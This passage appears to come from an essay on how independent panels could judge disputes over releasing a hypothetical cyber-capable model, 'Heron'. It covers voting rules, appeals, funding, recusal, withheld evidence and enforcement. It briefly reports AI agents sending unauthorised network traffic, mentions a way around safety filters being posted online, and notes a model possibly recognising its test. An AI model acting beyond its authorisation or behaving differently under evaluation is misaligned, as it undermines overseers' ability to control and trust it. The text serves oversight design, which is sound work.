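The review body publishes its opinion on 4 June, with the votes, the test results and the names of any members who stepped aside. A confidential annex describes the weaknesses Heron exploited and goes to the developer, the assessor and any regulator. The two members who dissented on the factual question explain that 200 more attempts would settle it for them, so both sides know what further testing to do.

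The developer sees the opinion shortly before publication and has seven days to reply. The panel publishes the reply unaltered beside its opinion. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a standard for companies' answers about who controls their systems: a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has. Most of this standard also suits a reply to a ruling. Heron's developer might meet it by writing that its head of security will add filters by 25 June and expects them to bring the success rate below 5%, but not by writing only "We take these concerns seriously."

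Either side has ten days to appeal to three new panellists. They decide afresh what the rule means but accept the first panel's view of the facts unless it overlooked evidence or made a serious error. The restriction stays in place during the appeal, and the new panel has two weeks to rule. There is no second appeal because it would mainly help whichever side could pay its lawyers for longer.

New evidence for or against the restriction can reopen the case at any time. In July, the developer shows that Heron with its new filters succeeded in only 3 of 200 attempts, and the panel lifts the restriction. In October, someone posts a way around the filters online, and the assessor files again. Kalkar and colleagues would also require a new assessment whenever the developer updates the model, since a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

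### Why the default matters

Suppose that each of the five panellists has a 70% chance of being right, whether the model is dangerous or safe, and that they make their mistakes independently. If n panellists are each right with probability p, the chance that at least m of them are right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = m to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k panellists from n. For a majority of five, m is 3, and the sum is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168. The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, which is considerably better than one panellist alone.

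A rule that the panel must be unanimous could mean that all five panellists must agree to block a model, or that all five must agree to release it. When the panellists disagree, the first rule releases the model and the second blocks it. Under the first rule, the panel blocks a dangerous model only when all five are right, which happens 16.8% of the time (0.7^5). Under the second, it blocks a dangerous model 99.8% of the time, because it releases one only when all five are wrong. But it also blocks a safe model 83.2% of the time, because one mistaken panellist is enough.

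| Votes needed to block | Chance of blocking a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (blocking needs unanimity) | 16.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| 3 (majority) | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 47.2% |
| 1 (release needs unanimity) | 99.8% | 83.2% |

The best voting rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose one disputed model in ten is dangerous, and releasing it does a hundred times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Over 100 disputes, a majority rule releases 1.6 dangerous models and blocks 14.7 safe ones, which together do as much harm as blocking about 178 safe models. If two votes are enough to block, that figure falls to 73. If one vote is enough, it is slightly higher, at 77. But if releasing a dangerous model is only ten times as bad as blocking a safe one, a majority rule does best.

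Cyber experts have no special authority on how much worse one mistake is than the other, so a legislature or public regulator should probably choose the voting rule. One sensible compromise would let two of Heron's panellists extend the hold by a few weeks, since a mistaken extension would do the developer relatively little harm, but require three for a lasting restriction.

These figures depend heavily on the panellists making independent mistakes, and people who read the same file don't. For example, in one dangerous case out of five, the file might lack the test that shows the model is dangerous. If each panellist is right 85% of the time with a complete file and 10% with an incomplete one, the average is still 70%, but the majority now catches a dangerous model only 78.0% of the time. A bigger panel hardly helps, because almost all the panellists would be wrong together whenever the test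 was missing. Fifteen panellists who share this file would be right about 80% of the time, compared with 95% for fifteen independent panellists.

Sharing a flawed file does the most damage under the most cautious rule, which requires unanimity for release. Under that rule, five independent panellists release a dangerous model 0.2% of the time, but five who share the flawed file release one 11.8% of the time. The Heron panel therefore probably gained more from asking the host for 60 new attempts than it would have from adding ten members.

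Unanimity is also less reassuring when everyone has read the same documents. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a rule in the Babylonian Talmud that freed the accused if every judge voted to convict, on the theory that judges who could find nothing in his favour hadn't looked hard enough.

### Two published designs

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (April 2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier described the choices facing an AI company that wanted a review body. They mostly listed options, because they thought the right design depended on the company. An internal board could get information more easily, but management could abolish it. A contract could make an outside board's decisions binding, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring them would be liability for breach of contract.

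The contract could also let the company's directors override a ruling by a majority at least as large as the board's. To overturn the 4–1 ruling on Heron, at least 80% of the directors would have to agree.

Schuett and colleagues warned that requiring too large a majority or too many members present would bias a board towards inaction. Where release is the default, that bias favours the developer, as in the top row of the table. They also worried that a company's other safety teams might become less careful if they relied on the board to catch their mistakes.

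Two boards had already failed. Google closed an advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. Axon, which makes tasers, announced plans in 2022 for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The resignations brought the members publicity but left only two people on the board to review Axon's next proposal.

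*Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, includes a term sheet for a body of five to seven people drawn from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. None can come from a laboratory or fund being judged. Members serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members can remove one. AI companies and large investors pay into a common account, and none can contribute more than 20% of the money. They must commit two years of funding before the body publishes its first judgment. The body dissolves if no laboratory or fund takes part within two years.

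These are good protections, but unlike the Heron panel, the body would judge whether companies' public statements about who can stop a dangerous project were real answers. It could ask Heron's developer who had the power to cancel the release and whether anyone had ever used it. It would not examine the model or decide whether 14 successes in 60 attempts were too many.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would give a separate supervisor the power to stop a release. The supervisor would work inside the developer under a contract, and the developer couldn't dismiss them. The proposal leaves the supervisor's rulebook for later, including how much evidence a stop would require and how a developer could appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to start with public answers because a company can publish those without anyone else's agreement. That is a reasonable political judgment, but it postpones the hardest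 parts of the design. They disclose that three of the four of them also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### Delay and withheld evidence

The Heron panel took 23 days from filing to opinion, so a review at that pace would last longer than safety testing that took only days. In 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its most powerful models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

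The best remedy is to prepare as much as possible in advance, with a standing list of panellists, a secure host ready to run the model, and a fixed deadline. This costs money, because experts and computers have to be available even when nobody has filed a dispute. The deadline also limits what the panel can do. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a panel of five to seven would spend 40 to 60 hours in total on each paper's confidential evidence, or roughly six to twelve hours per person. That might be enough to check an argument against its evidence, but the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. A panel with three weeks would have to test only one or two claims.

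Delays can also accumulate. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If Heron's successor is in training before anyone has settled what Heron can do, the developer has what they call "review debt". They point out that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July.

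A developer can also hold back evidence, and the panel may not know what is missing. Kalkar and colleagues would let a developer that objects to a request propose an alternative, and the access authority would then make a binding decision. If a gap remains, reviewers can conclude that the evidence is insufficient. This prevents a developer from passing by hiding its worst results only if the model stays on hold after such a conclusion. If the default is release, a developer can get its model released by withholding enough evidence.

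Part of the burden falls on honest organisations that can't produce the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on a contractor for data from its automated system and couldn't give state auditors complete and timely records. A small developer that built its product on another company's model could easily be in the same position. Assessors would also have a reason to ask for too much, since any refusal would count against the developer. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that assessors record their plan before testing starts and that an oversight body decide whether each request is proportionate.

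### Scarce experts, tied votes and money

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an evaluation field of a few specialised private organisations and a few government agencies, often focused on particular risks. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same social circles and think about AI risk in similar ways. Panellists drawn from this field may make the same mistakes even when they read different files.

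Strict recusal rules help with personal ties, but they can remove the people who understand the evidence best. If Heron's panellists were right only 60% of the time instead of 70%, a majority of five would be right 68.3% of the time. A panel of outsiders could therefore be slightly worse than one of the conflicted experts it replaced, assuming the expert's ties didn't affect his judgment. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a compromise in which industry researchers give the panel recorded advice on technical points but can't vote, though a persuasive adviser may still settle the question.

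Nobody knows how often real panellists are right. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators the way forensic laboratories test their analysts, with simulated cases mixed into their ordinary work where possible. An administrator could slip an old dispute with a known answer into a panel's caseload and see how the panel voted. This would use up some of the experts' limited time, and there may not yet be enough settled disputes.

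Recusal can also produce ties. If one of Heron's panellists stepped aside late and nobody replaced them, the remaining four would split evenly in 26.5% of cases. A substitute who has read the file from the start prevents this, but takes up a sixth expert's time.

The panel may also split between several remedies. For example, two members might want to block Heron entirely, two might allow only vetted firms to use it, and one might release it to everyone. The administrator can rank the options by severity and choose the strictest one for which a majority wants that remedy or a stricter one. Four of the five members want at least the restriction to vetted firms, so that becomes the ruling, even though only two chose it.

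Funding is harder to arrange. The term sheet limits each contributor to 20% of the budget, which makes a panel less dependent on any one developer but means it needs at least five contributors. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only laboratories to join, they could provide at most 60%, and investors would have to find the rest.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring AI companies to pay into a fund, whose independent administrator would choose the reviewers. They compare this to the fees drug companies have paid since 1992 for the US government to review their medicines. Part of the fund would be reserved for re-examining contested findings, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block a re-examination. The main drawback is political, since Congress or a state would have to pass the law. The administrator would also become very powerful and need its own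 supervision.

### Rulings ignored and findings kept secret

A developer might release Heron after losing. If its contract with the panel set a penalty of $50 million and the developer expected to earn $200 million from an early release, breaking the contract would be profitable. A larger penalty would help, but few companies would voluntarily agree to one. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to do business only with supervised developers, which would make defiance more expensive. They accept that an unwilling developer could still withdraw or move its work abroad, and that lasting oversight needs a law.

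A regulator with the legal power to stop a dangerous release could also stop a harmless one by mistake, so the law needs a quick appeal and a time limit on emergency orders. The regulator also has to be willing to use its power. Switzerland's financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and took many lesser measures, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues would make an AI supervisor record its decisions not to act, for others to review.

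Publishing a finding can also cause harm. A published opinion that Heron breaks into almost one in four well-defended networks might encourage someone to steal Heron. The confidential annex protects the technical details, but readers have to trust the panel's account of evidence they can't see, as they do with parts of METR's reviews.

The problem is worse if even the panel can't safely see the evidence, for example because it would help someone build a biological weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a developer can mention such evidence as context but can't rely on it to claim that a model is below a threshold. This removes the advantage of extreme secrecy, but it also means that a developer with a safe model can't clear it if the test materials are too dangerous for the panel to see.

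The opposite case, in which an assessor has alarming evidence that nobody else may see, is harder. Applying the same rule would allow the model's release, while making an exception would let the assessor block a product on its word alone. A government laboratory with the right security clearances could examine the evidence for both sides, but a developer in one country might not trust another country's laboratory to do so.

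### When the tests can't settle the question

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the 2023 paper on ethics boards, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. "It's a mess," she said. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic warned in November 2026 that tests using a single prompt may not reveal what a model does later in a conversation.

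A panel can limit its approval of a claim to a narrow scope, but that scope may exclude what people are worried about. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which a panel accepts that a model is below a threshold for helping to make weapons of mass destruction. The panel notes that the grading software disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of answers, that the model had no agent tools, and that nobody checked whether it recognised the test. It still finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope. The Heron dispute was entirely about the lack of tools. A panel should therefore also ask whether a claim's scope matches how people will use the model, though this will lead it to reject many claims that are true within their stated scope.

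Kalkar and colleagues would have verifiers disclose when no reliable method exists for a question, and would pay for research to develop better ones. That research may take years, but the panel has only weeks, so it has to distinguish uncertainty that more testing can reduce from uncertainty that would remain. Several hundred more attempts would show fairly precisely how often Heron breaks into the simulated network, but not whether a real company's network, with staff watching for intruders, is easier or harder to attack. If nobody can answer that, the panel should rule that the evidence is insufficient, and the default then determines whether the public gets Heron.
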